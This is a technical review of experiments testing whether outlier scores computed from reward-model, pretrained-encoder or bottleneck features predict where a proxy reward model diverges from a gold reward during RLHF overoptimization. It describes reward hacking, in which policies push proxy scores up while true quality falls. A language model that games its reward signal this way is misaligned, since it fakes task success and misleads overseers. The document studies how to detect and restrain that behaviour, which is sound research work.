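# Testing reward model outlier scores against gold-reward error

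## Background: proxy rewards, gold rewards and outlier scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to what people prefer, without anyone having to write down what a good answer is. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training then shifts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a finite set of comparisons, and this training favors responses it overrates as much as those it rates correctly. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

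Fresh human judgments at every stage of training would reveal the problem, but they are expensive. An outlier score is a cheaper substitute. The reward model, or another language model, represents each response as a feature vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The outlier score measures how far that vector lies from the vectors of familiar responses. If the distance is large, the reward model is extrapolating, and the reward it assigns is presumably less reliable. Testing this requires the true reward of each response, which ordinary training doesn't provide, so researchers use the scores of a second, usually larger reward model as the true rewards.

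### Learning a reward from comparisons

A preference dataset consists of prompts $x$, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties the probability of each choice to a difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training the reward model means minimizing the negative log of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

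$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a single linear layer, the reward head. The reward is $r(x,y) = w^\top e(x,y)$, where $e(x,y)$ is the feature vector at the last layer. This vector has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B and 768 for the smallest GPT-2, according to a table in Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the features were fixed, fitting $w$ would be a logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. In practice, training updates the whole network, so the features change too.

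The loss contains only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. A raw reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and subtracting one reward model's output from another's makes sense only after both are on a common scale.

### Optimizing against the reward

The language model under optimization is called the policy. It normally starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, one that has learned to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), then updates the policy in small steps to raise

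$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the two assign to the policy's responses. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to the starting model, and some experiments set it to zero.

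Best-of-n sampling changes no weights at all. It draws $n$ responses from the starting model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest. Raising $n$ applies more optimization pressure, and the literature usually measures the pressure with the formula

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 at $n = 60{,}000$. Most papers state the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that $n$ draws rarely repeat one, which is usually true of long free-form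 answers but not of short factual ones.

Either method yields an optimization trajectory: a sequence of saved policies (checkpoints) for PPO, or a sequence of selections as $n$ grows.

### The synthetic setup

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the experiment that most later tests are based on.

1. Take a large reward model and freeze it. This is the gold reward model.
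2. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy, score both with the gold model, and mark the higher one as preferred.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Optimize the policy against the proxy alone.
5. At each point of the trajectory, sample responses and score them with both models.
6. Put the two sets of scores on a common scale and subtract gold from proxy. The difference is the reward gap.

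Testing an outlier score adds one computation at step 5. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) saved samples every ten PPO steps and recorded a gold reward, a proxy reward and an uncertainty value for them. Best-of-n needs only one large pool of $N$ responses per prompt. If the pool is sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, the response in position $i$ has the highest proxy reward in a random draw of $n$ with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for every $n$ from the same pool, and the same weights give the expected outlier score.

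Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and their policies had 1.2 or 6 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out 10% for validation. To put the scores on a common scale, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on validation data.

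Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves describe the gold reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, but in both $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The team chose the best-of-n form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the form was a prediction for the larger values of $n$. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly with the proxy's size, and for either method a larger proxy has a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also help, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

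Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. An outlier score could have the same problem as KL, since a threshold set on best-of-n samples may not work for PPO.

Gao and colleagues also separated two reasons for the gap between proxy and gold reward. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, selecting for high proxy reward partly selects for noise. When the noise and the gold reward are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward rises on average by only half as much as the proxy reward. The selected responses need not be unusual in this case. The second reason is that optimization moves responses outside the region where the proxy had training data, where it tracks the gold reward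 less closely. The team expected this second effect to account for most of the eventual fall in gold reward. Outlier scores are meant to detect the second effect and have no obvious way to detect noise in responses similar to the training data, but both effects contribute to the reward gap.

The setup has a known limit: it measures the proxy's departure from the gold model, and a gold model has errors of its own.

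### Open versions

The original experiments used closed models, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the setup on a smaller scale with open ones. Their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy (1.4 billion parameters) and the proxies (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion) came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The comparisons covered 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, the team also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped. They ran best-of-n up to $n = 12{,}500$, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps.

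Gold reward rose and then fell here as well. Under best-of-n, though, this was hard to see without the label noise, at least at the values of $n$ that were computationally feasible. Sampling and scoring responses to 1,000 prompts at the largest $n$ took roughly 700 GPU-hours. This matters for testing a warning sign, because a trajectory that barely overoptimizes contains few large errors to detect.

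Coste and colleagues studied ensemble disagreement, an alternative warning sign to outlier scores. They trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds and used the variance of the five rewards to measure uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of that variance from the average reward, or using the lowest of the five rewards, eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. PPO also needed a small KL penalty. An ensemble requires several reward models in memory, while an outlier score needs one network and a precomputed matrix.

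Of the five 44-million-parameter proxies in the same experiments, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This is in some tension with Gao and colleagues' finding, based on what they called weak evidence, that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. Validation loss may be a fair guide to robustness across model sizes but a poor one between seeds, so a warning at the level of individual responses would be worth having.

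*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later used the same design at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting more preference data therefore delays overoptimization, but eliminating it this way would take far more data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applied the gold-and-proxy design to reward models that write out a verdict on a pair of responses. These models don't assign a scalar reward to a single response, so the reward gap defined above has no direct counterpart for them.

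### Three feature spaces

A feature space is the set of vectors that a network layer produces for prompt-response pairs. The same response can be ordinary in one space and extreme in another, so an outlier score is defined only for a specific layer.

Pretrained encoder features come from a language model with no preference training. They reflect what was useful for modeling text in general, such as topic, style and grammar, along with much that is unrelated to quality.

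Reward model features are taken from the proxy after preference training, usually from the last layer, just before the reward head. The proxy computes its reward from these features. Training may have weakened information that was not needed to predict the preference labels. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) reports such a loss in text classifiers, along with a loss of the ability to detect some kinds of unfamiliar text.

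The remaining option is a compact latent layer, an extra narrow stage between the network and the reward, trained together with the reward. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) implements this layer as an information bottleneck. An encoder head maps each response to a Gaussian distribution over a short latent vector, and a small network computes the reward from a sample of that distribution. The training objective combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on the KL divergence between each response's Gaussian and a fixed Gaussian centered at zero. Keeping information about a response in the latent vector increases this penalty, so the model learns to keep only information that helps predict preferences enough to offset the increase.

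### Two outlier scores

The most common outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance. Choose a reference set of responses, compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their feature vectors, and for a new vector $s$ take

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this formula in the compact latent layer, with responses from the SFT model as the reference set. The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the reference responses vary along it. Take two dimensions, a mean of zero, and variances of 4 and 0.25 with no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary Euclidean terms. Their Mahalanobis distances are

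$$\sqrt{2^2/4} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{2^2/0.25} = 4$$

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away because the reference responses hardly vary in that direction.

Zhang and colleagues use a different formula, the leverage score, which comes from regression analysis:

$$U(e) = \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

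The sum runs over the feature vectors $e_i$ of all chosen and rejected responses in the proxy's training data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive regularizer. Their full uncertainty value multiplies $U$ by a constant, which does not affect the ranking of responses.

The regularizer keeps $M$ invertible even when there are fewer reference responses than dimensions, which is a concern with 4,096 dimensions. It also reduces the effect of low-variance directions on the score. Suppose 100 reference responses have the mean and variances of the example above. With $\lambda = 0$, the two points have leverage scores of 0.1 and 0.4, the same 1:4 ratio as before. With $\lambda = 100$, a deliberately large value, the scores are about 0.09 and 0.18, a ratio of 1:2.

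Centering makes a bigger difference. Mahalanobis distance is measured from the reference mean and leverage from the origin, and the two rank responses identically only if the mean is zero and $\lambda$ is negligible. Consider a single feature with a reference mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A response at 10 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, and one at 0 has a distance of 10. Leverage reverses the order because it is zero at the origin and positive at 10. It reflects how well the training data determine the reward $w^\top e$, and a feature vector of zero gives a reward of zero whatever $w$ is. A comparison that uses leverage in one feature space and Mahalanobis distance in another therefore changes both the feature space and the centering.

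Neither formula contains the gold reward or the proxy reward. The proxy may correctly score a response that is unusual because it is unusually good, and it may give the wrong score to one that looks ordinary. Only data can show whether the outlier score rises where the proxy is wrong, and in which feature space it does so best.

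## The case for the reward model's own features

The proxy's reward is $w^\top e(x,y)$, so an error in the weights $w$ affects the reward only through the last-layer features $e(x,y)$. The preference data determine the weights well in directions where the training responses had large feature values, and poorly elsewhere. If optimization finds responses with large values in a poorly determined direction, their rewards can be badly wrong, and an outlier score in the same feature space should detect them.

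In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of their work, Zhang, Ton and colleagues argue that pretraining on large amounts of text gives the network features that work for many tasks. The reward head depends entirely on the preference data, so they consider it more likely to fail on unfamiliar responses. They cite two earlier findings in which the features were good enough and the head was at fault. Refitting only the last layer of a frozen network, on a small dataset without misleading correlations, can make the network much more robust to those correlations. And a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels can still classify well once researchers fit a new head to correct labels.

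The claim about general-purpose features would support using a pretrained encoder just as well. Only the reward model's own features are the input to its head, and the mathematical argument builds on this.

### From errors in the head to errors in the reward

Let $\hat w$ be the trained head, and suppose that the true reward $r^*$ is nearly linear in the proxy's features. That is, some ideal head $w^*$ reproduces it up to a remainder $\eta$ that never exceeds a constant $c$ in size:

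$$r^*(x,y) = w^{*\top} e(x,y) + \eta(x,y), \qquad |\eta(x,y)| \le c$$

Subtracting the proxy reward gives

$$r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y) = (w^* - \hat w)^\top e(x,y) + \eta(x,y)$$

The matrix $M$ from the leverage score is positive definite, so it has an invertible square root. Inserting $M^{1/2}M^{-1/2}$ between the two vectors and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths) gives

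$$\big|(w^* - \hat w)^\top e\big| \le \sqrt{(w^* - \hat w)^\top M\,(w^* - \hat w)}\;\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

The second factor is the leverage score $U(e)$. The first measures the error in the head, counting it most heavily in directions with plenty of training data. Theory developed for neural bandits, algorithms that learn which options pay off while tracking their own uncertainty, supplies a limit $b$ on this first factor that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The result is the bound of Zhang and colleagues:

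$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \le b\,U(e) + c$$

For example, suppose there are two features, $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $b = 1$, and $c = 0$. The first weight can then be off by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 1. A response with features (3, 0) has a leverage of 0.3, and one with features (0, 3) has a leverage of 3. These are also the largest possible errors in their rewards.

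A response's actual error can be smaller than the largest possible error. If the first weight is off by 0.1 and the second is exactly right, the familiar response (3, 0) has an error of 0.3 and the outlier (0, 3) has none. Both errors satisfy the bound, but the outlier score ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The score tracks error more closely on average over many possible heads. In Bayesian linear regression, the uncertainty about the head has a covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$, and the typical error of a response is then exactly proportional to its leverage. But a single training run produces only one head, so if the policy moves most of its responses in the same direction, their errors all depend on whether that head is wrong in that direction.

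The theorem also makes a strong assumption, that the network is infinitely wide and its neural tangent kernel, a matrix describing how small weight changes affect the outputs on different inputs, is positive definite. In this limit, training behaves like fitting a linear model on fixed features. A real proxy has finite width, and preference training changes its features. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier work that successfully applied the same theory to fine-tuning language models. The bound is therefore a reasonable motivation for the score, but not a guarantee for a particular reward model.

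Near-linearity matters even more for a test against gold rewards. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant $c$ when they compare responses, which is harmless for the bound because $c$ is the same for every response, but the remainder $\eta$ varies between responses. Two responses with identical proxy features get the same proxy reward and the same leverage, so if the gold model rates them differently, the score cannot be used to tell which proxy reward is wrong. In a synthetic experiment, the gold reward is linear in the gold model's own last-layer features, but it need not be close to linear in those of a smaller network trained on noisy labels.

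A further difficulty is that the head learns only from the difference between the two feature vectors in a pair, while $M$ adds up the vectors one at a time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, evaluates a Bayesian linear head that uses the differences instead:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i (e_i^+ - e_i^-)(e_i^+ - e_i^-)^\top$$

Here $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ belong to the chosen and rejected responses. The exact Bayesian approximation would also give more weight to pairs whose two responses the model scores similarly, but *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation.

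The two matrices can give very different uncertainties. Suppose a feature equals 10 for both responses in each of 100 training pairs, perhaps because it encodes the topic of the prompt. With $\lambda = 1$, its entry in $M$ is 20,001 and its entry in $H$ is 1. A new response with the value 10 has an uncertainty of about 0.07 under $M$ and 10 under $H$. The high uncertainty under $H$ is correct, because the comparisons contain no information about the weight on this feature. The error under $M$ is harmless when ranking responses to one prompt, because a shared feature cancels out, but it can distort a comparison of reward gaps across prompts.

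### The gold-reward experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on Anthropic HH, which contains about 170,000 dialogues with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. The proxy and the policy both started from LLaMA-7B. The published paper describes the gold model as LLaMA-13B, but their more detailed preprint specifies Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA-13B, for Anthropic HH.

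The team trained the proxy on half of each preference dataset and optimized the policy on the other half. They sampled each training label from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probability, then mislabeled 30% of the pairs at random. The proxies had accuracies of 0.69 on Anthropic HH and 0.76 on TL;DR. PPO ran for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty.

Using samples saved every ten steps, the team compared the leverage score with the disagreement within two ensembles, one of three 7B reward models and one of three 3B models. The 3B ensemble was meant to be roughly the size of the single 7B proxy. Error here is the absolute difference between gold and proxy reward, so it counts both underrated and overrated responses.

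On both datasets, gold reward eventually fell while proxy reward kept rising, and the leverage score generally increased as the two diverged. It also rose when plotted against the absolute difference between them. The published version adds Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Zhang and colleagues report a positive correlation for leverage, similar to the 7B ensemble's, and a much weaker one for the 3B ensemble.

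The 3B ensemble failed most clearly on TL;DR, where its disagreement did not rise steadily with the reward difference and the correlation was negative. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' poorer predictions of the preferences. The ensemble is also at a disadvantage because its disagreement reflects the uncertainty of three 3B models, while the error under study is that of a 7B proxy. The 7B ensemble is a fairer comparison because its members are the same size as the proxy, and leverage performed about as well as that ensemble.

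The preprint also includes a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that measures uncertainty by similarity to training examples. It used the same last-layer features and 2,000 randomly chosen training points, with the similarity

$$k(e,e') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|e-e'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. On Anthropic HH its uncertainty behaved much like leverage. On TL;DR it climbed between steps 100 and 500, when gold and proxy reward still agreed, and leveled off after about step 500. The plateau may follow from the formula, because a response far from every training point has a similarity near zero to all of them, and moving it further away adds almost nothing. Leverage has no such ceiling. The Gaussian process therefore raised the alarm too early and then stopped responding, although it read the same features as the leverage score. Good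 features alone don't guarantee a good outlier score.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that an outlier score computed from ordinary reward model features follows the reward gap, but the evidence is limited. Leverage and reward error both tend to grow during PPO, so they would be correlated across checkpoints even if leverage could not identify the bad responses within a checkpoint. The main comparison also includes no score from pretrained encoder features, so it cannot show that preference training improved the feature space. In some other experiments, distance in ordinary reward model features was misleading.

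### Using leverage to restrain the policy

If leverage identifies unreliable rewards, penalizing high leverage during training should produce better policies. The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of each response's uncertainty from its reward. Zhang and colleagues propose a less pessimistic method called adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which penalizes the policy's average movement in feature space.

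AdvPO considers every head within the confidence region around $\hat w$ and optimizes the policy against the one least favorable to it. Let $g$ be the policy's average feature vector minus the average for a set of reference answers. Leaving out the KL term, the worst case over the region has a closed form:

$$\min_{w}\; g^\top w \;=\; g^\top \hat w - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

AdvPO's penalty is the leverage of the responses' average difference from the reference. Suppose two responses differ from the reference by (0, 3) and (0, −3), with the matrix $M$ from the first example. Each has a leverage of 3, so a penalty on single responses would apply to both. Their average difference is zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty. The length of an average vector is at most the average of the vectors' lengths, so AdvPO is never more pessimistic than the simpler penalty for the same confidence region.

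In the synthetic experiment, AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the leverage of the responses stable. The team then trained proxies on real human preferences and compared the final policies on 200 Anthropic HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time, and three human annotators settled ties and inconsistent verdicts.

With the simple per-response penalty, the policy beat ordinary PPO on TL;DR by 50% to 30%, with the remaining comparisons tied. On Anthropic HH it won by 33.5% to 27%, or 67 wins to 54 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same penalty did worse on both datasets when it used the 3B ensemble instead of leverage. AdvPO beat PPO on TL;DR by 75% to 18%, but much of that advantage came from the reference answers, since the margin shrank to 55% to 39% when PPO used them too.

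The rule for choosing the final policy also differed. According to the preprint, the team selected the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, but selected the AdvPO checkpoint by looking for high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from choosing a safer checkpoint. That would be a practical use for leverage, but weaker evidence that leverage measures the error of individual rewards, because many restraints on a policy reduce overoptimization, including a plain KL penalty.

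### Prediction error as an outlier score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity without a covariance matrix. They freeze part of a reward model, called the target $T$, and train a second network, the predictor $P$, to reproduce its features on ordinary responses. The outlier score is the remaining error:

$$\alpha(x,y) = \|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

The predictor should be accurate on the kinds of responses it has seen and inaccurate on others. The idea comes from random network distillation, which encourages a reinforcement learning agent to explore by rewarding it for situations with high prediction error. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the error from the reward, a method they call caution.

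Yu and colleagues' main test used best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per problem, and a reward model based on DeBERTa, a text encoder, scored them. They trained the predictor on the same language model's answers to training problems. They measured whether the final answer was correct instead of using a gold reward model. They normalized the reward and the prediction error and combined them with a variable weight, from 0 (reward only) to 1 (prediction error only). For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a randomly initialized target network.

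With the reward alone, accuracy peaked at 78.9% and then fell to 71.2% at $n = 512$. The table shows how the accuracy at $n = 512$ depended on the penalty.

| Penalty weight | Reward model features | Random-network features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The reward model's features worked better than random features at every positive weight. At a weight of 0.8, they recovered 9.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 3.7 for random features. The random-network penalty also never raised peak accuracy above the 78.9% that the reward model reached alone.

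Accuracy also rose with the depth of the target. On a smaller set of 100 problems, using the first 2 layers of the reward model gave 77% accuracy at the largest $n$, and using the first 10 gave 84%. The difference is only seven problems, and the predictor became deeper along with the target. Still, one would expect this trend if later layers contain more task-relevant information.

Reconstructing the features more closely did not improve accuracy. Two predictors with a more elaborate architecture had a reconstruction loss of 0.127, about half that of four simpler ones (0.242 to 0.281). But their final accuracies were only 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that a strong predictor also reconstructs unfamiliar features well. A perfect copy of the target would have zero error on every response, so it could not detect outliers. A low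 loss on reference responses therefore does not show that this kind of score is reliable.

These results show that learned features are better than random ones, but a random network is a poor substitute for a pretrained encoder. The natural control would be the same DeBERTa model before preference training. Yu and colleagues credit the success to the reward model's task representations in one place and to pretrained features in another, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The target consists of the first 10 layers, whereas the head computes the reward from the last layer, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument doesn't directly apply to the target.

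Better selection also does not show that a score correlates with reward error. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with the reward alone peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% at $n = 512$. Selecting by prediction error alone, with a predictor trained only on GSM8K, gave 22.1%, twice the 11.0% from combining it with the reward. Choosing at random is equivalent to $n = 1$, so its accuracy was at most 17.3%. Prediction error therefore picked correct answers more often than chance without using the reward. It may be a second, crude measure of answer quality rather than a measure of where the reward model is wrong.

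Formatting may explain part of this gain in accuracy. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a fixed marker. In one case study, a long, incorrect answer without the marker ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. In all the case studies, the reward favors wrong answers that lack the marker, and the penalty favors correct answers that include it. Yu and colleagues also note that on easier problems most answers contain the correct number, and that the penalty at least removes badly formatted ones. If the grading depends on the marker, some of the gain comes from better formatting. Grading the answers without relying on the marker would show how much.

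Their mathematical analysis represents responses as Gaussian vectors and assumes that the proxy is exactly right within a small set of familiar directions and can be wrong only outside it. Under these assumptions, penalizing the component outside the set removes nearly all of the relative loss as $n$ grows. But a gold-reward test is supposed to check whether all the error lies in unfamiliar directions, so an analysis that assumes this cannot settle the question. The theorem also covers random target networks if they are wide enough, so it cannot explain why random features did so much worse in the experiment.

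### Pretrained and preference-trained features compared

*RewardUQ* comes closer to the missing comparison. It trained uncertainty methods on top of Qwen3 models, which had no reward training, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Two of the methods freeze the language model and learn only from its features: a Bayesian linear head, whose uncertainty has the form of a leverage score, and an ensemble of small networks. Both did significantly better with the Skywork features. With the Qwen3 features, they did worse than methods that also adapt the language model.

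A ranking score measured each method's success on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. Each method gives every response a reward and an interval around it, and a prediction counts as confident if the two intervals in a pair don't overlap. The score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes.

The ranking score in *RewardUQ* depends on the accuracy of the reward as well as the quality of the uncertainty. Suppose a method labels a random half of its predictions confident, so its uncertainty gives no information about errors. With the paper's settings, the method scores 0.12 if the reward model is right 70% of the time and 0.31 if it is right 90% of the time. Skywork features could therefore score higher because they yield a more accurate reward, even if distance in that feature space were no better at locating errors. RewardBench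 also consists of fixed pairs, while a reward gap test needs responses from a policy being optimized against the proxy.

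## The case for pretrained encoder features

*RewardUQ* favored features with reward training, but features without it may expose outliers that reward training hides. Preference training changes a network so that its features predict which response people will choose, and nothing in the loss preserves other information. Suppose the policy starts producing responses that are odd in a way that didn't affect the preference labels. Their reward model features may be close to those of ordinary good responses, in which case the proxy gives them a high reward and an outlier score computed from the same features stays low. A pretrained encoder may still place them far from the reference set, because preference training hasn't removed the information that distinguishes them. In the error bound for leverage, these errors belong to the remainder $\eta$, which the score does not measure.

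If training only shrinks a feature direction, an outlier's Mahalanobis distance along it stays the same, because the distance divides by the reference set's spread. Suppose repetitiveness has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set and a very repetitive response is 10 from the mean, for a distance of 10. If training shrinks this direction tenfold, the standard deviation becomes 0.1 and the response is 1 from the mean, so the distance is still 10. If training also adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1 along the same direction, the total standard deviation is about 1.005 and the distance falls to about 1. Shrinking alone can lower the leverage score, because its regularizer $\lambda$ doesn't shrink with the features.

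### Shifts of style and shifts of meaning

The main controlled comparison comes from text classifiers. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) computed the same outlier scores from RoBERTa, a text encoder with 110 million parameters, before and after training it to classify the reference texts.

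The experiments covered two kinds of outlier, with four pairs of datasets for each. In a shift of style or source, the classes stay the same. For example, the reference set contains short movie reviews and the outliers are long ones, or the reference set contains tweets and the outliers are Wikipedia comments. In a shift of meaning, the source stays the same but the text belongs to a class absent from training, such as a new topic in a news dataset or a new kind of request to a dialogue system.

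The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability (in percent) that a score ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random reference text. Random guessing would give 50. The nearest-neighbor score is the average distance to the ten closest reference texts, and the last row shows a combined score.

| Outlier score | Style or source | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, pretrained | 93.29 | 74.22 | 83.76 |
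| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.25 | 88.54 | 80.39 |
| Nearest neighbor, pretrained | 92.66 | 78.72 | 85.69 |
| Nearest neighbor, fine-tuned | 72.58 | 89.47 | 81.02 |
| Combined Mahalanobis | 92.24 | 86.44 | 89.34 |

Fine-tuning made style shifts harder to detect and shifts of meaning easier to detect, whichever distance the team used. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal texts, the Mahalanobis score missed 81% of the style outliers in fine-tuned features, but only 30% in pretrained ones. For shifts of meaning, it missed 34% in fine-tuned features and 71% in pretrained ones.

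The texts in the style comparisons also differ greatly in length (averages of 19 and 230 tokens in one pair of datasets, 17 and 68 in the other), while those in the meaning comparisons barely differ. Pretrained encoders may therefore owe part of their advantage to detecting length. The size of the advantage depends on the encoder. Pretrained BERT and a larger RoBERTa accepted about 60% of the style outliers, twice as many as the smaller RoBERTa but fewer than their own fine-tuned versions.

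Even with the same encoder, results depend on how a text is turned into a single vector. The main experiment used the vector at a special summary token. Averaging over all tokens in the first and last layers reduced the share of accepted meaning outliers from 71% to 48% but raised the share of accepted style outliers from 30% to 36%. A poor result from one kind of pretrained vector is therefore weak evidence against pretrained features in general.

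### What fine-tuning removes

To find out why detection declined, Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints while fine-tuning RoBERTa on the short movie reviews. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on each checkpoint's features to predict two properties unrelated to sentiment, namely sentence length and whether two neighboring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, sentiment accuracy rose, both probes became less accurate, and the Mahalanobis score became worse at detecting the long reviews.

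This fits the argument, but many things change together during training, so the team tried three ways of preserving the pretrained features. Training the new classification head alone before training the whole network worked best. It reduced the share of accepted style outliers from 81% to 60%, which supports the explanation, but raised the share of accepted meaning outliers from 34% to 42%. The original pretrained features still did far better on style.

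Since no single network did well on both kinds of shift, the team combined the two distances in a score called GNOME:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)-m_{\mathrm{pre}}}{s_{\mathrm{pre}}} + \frac{D_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-m_{\mathrm{ft}}}{s_{\mathrm{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{ft}}$ are squared Mahalanobis distances to the nearest class in the pretrained and fine-tuned features, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out reference texts. Standardizing keeps the distance with the larger scale from dominating the sum. Without standardizing, the share of accepted style outliers rose from 37% to 44%.

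The combined score accepted 36.5% of outliers on average, compared with 50.3% for pretrained features alone and 57.4% for fine-tuned features alone. It requires running two networks, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Adding the distances from two fine-tuned networks with different random seeds accepted 56.1% of outliers, and using five networks accepted 55.4%.

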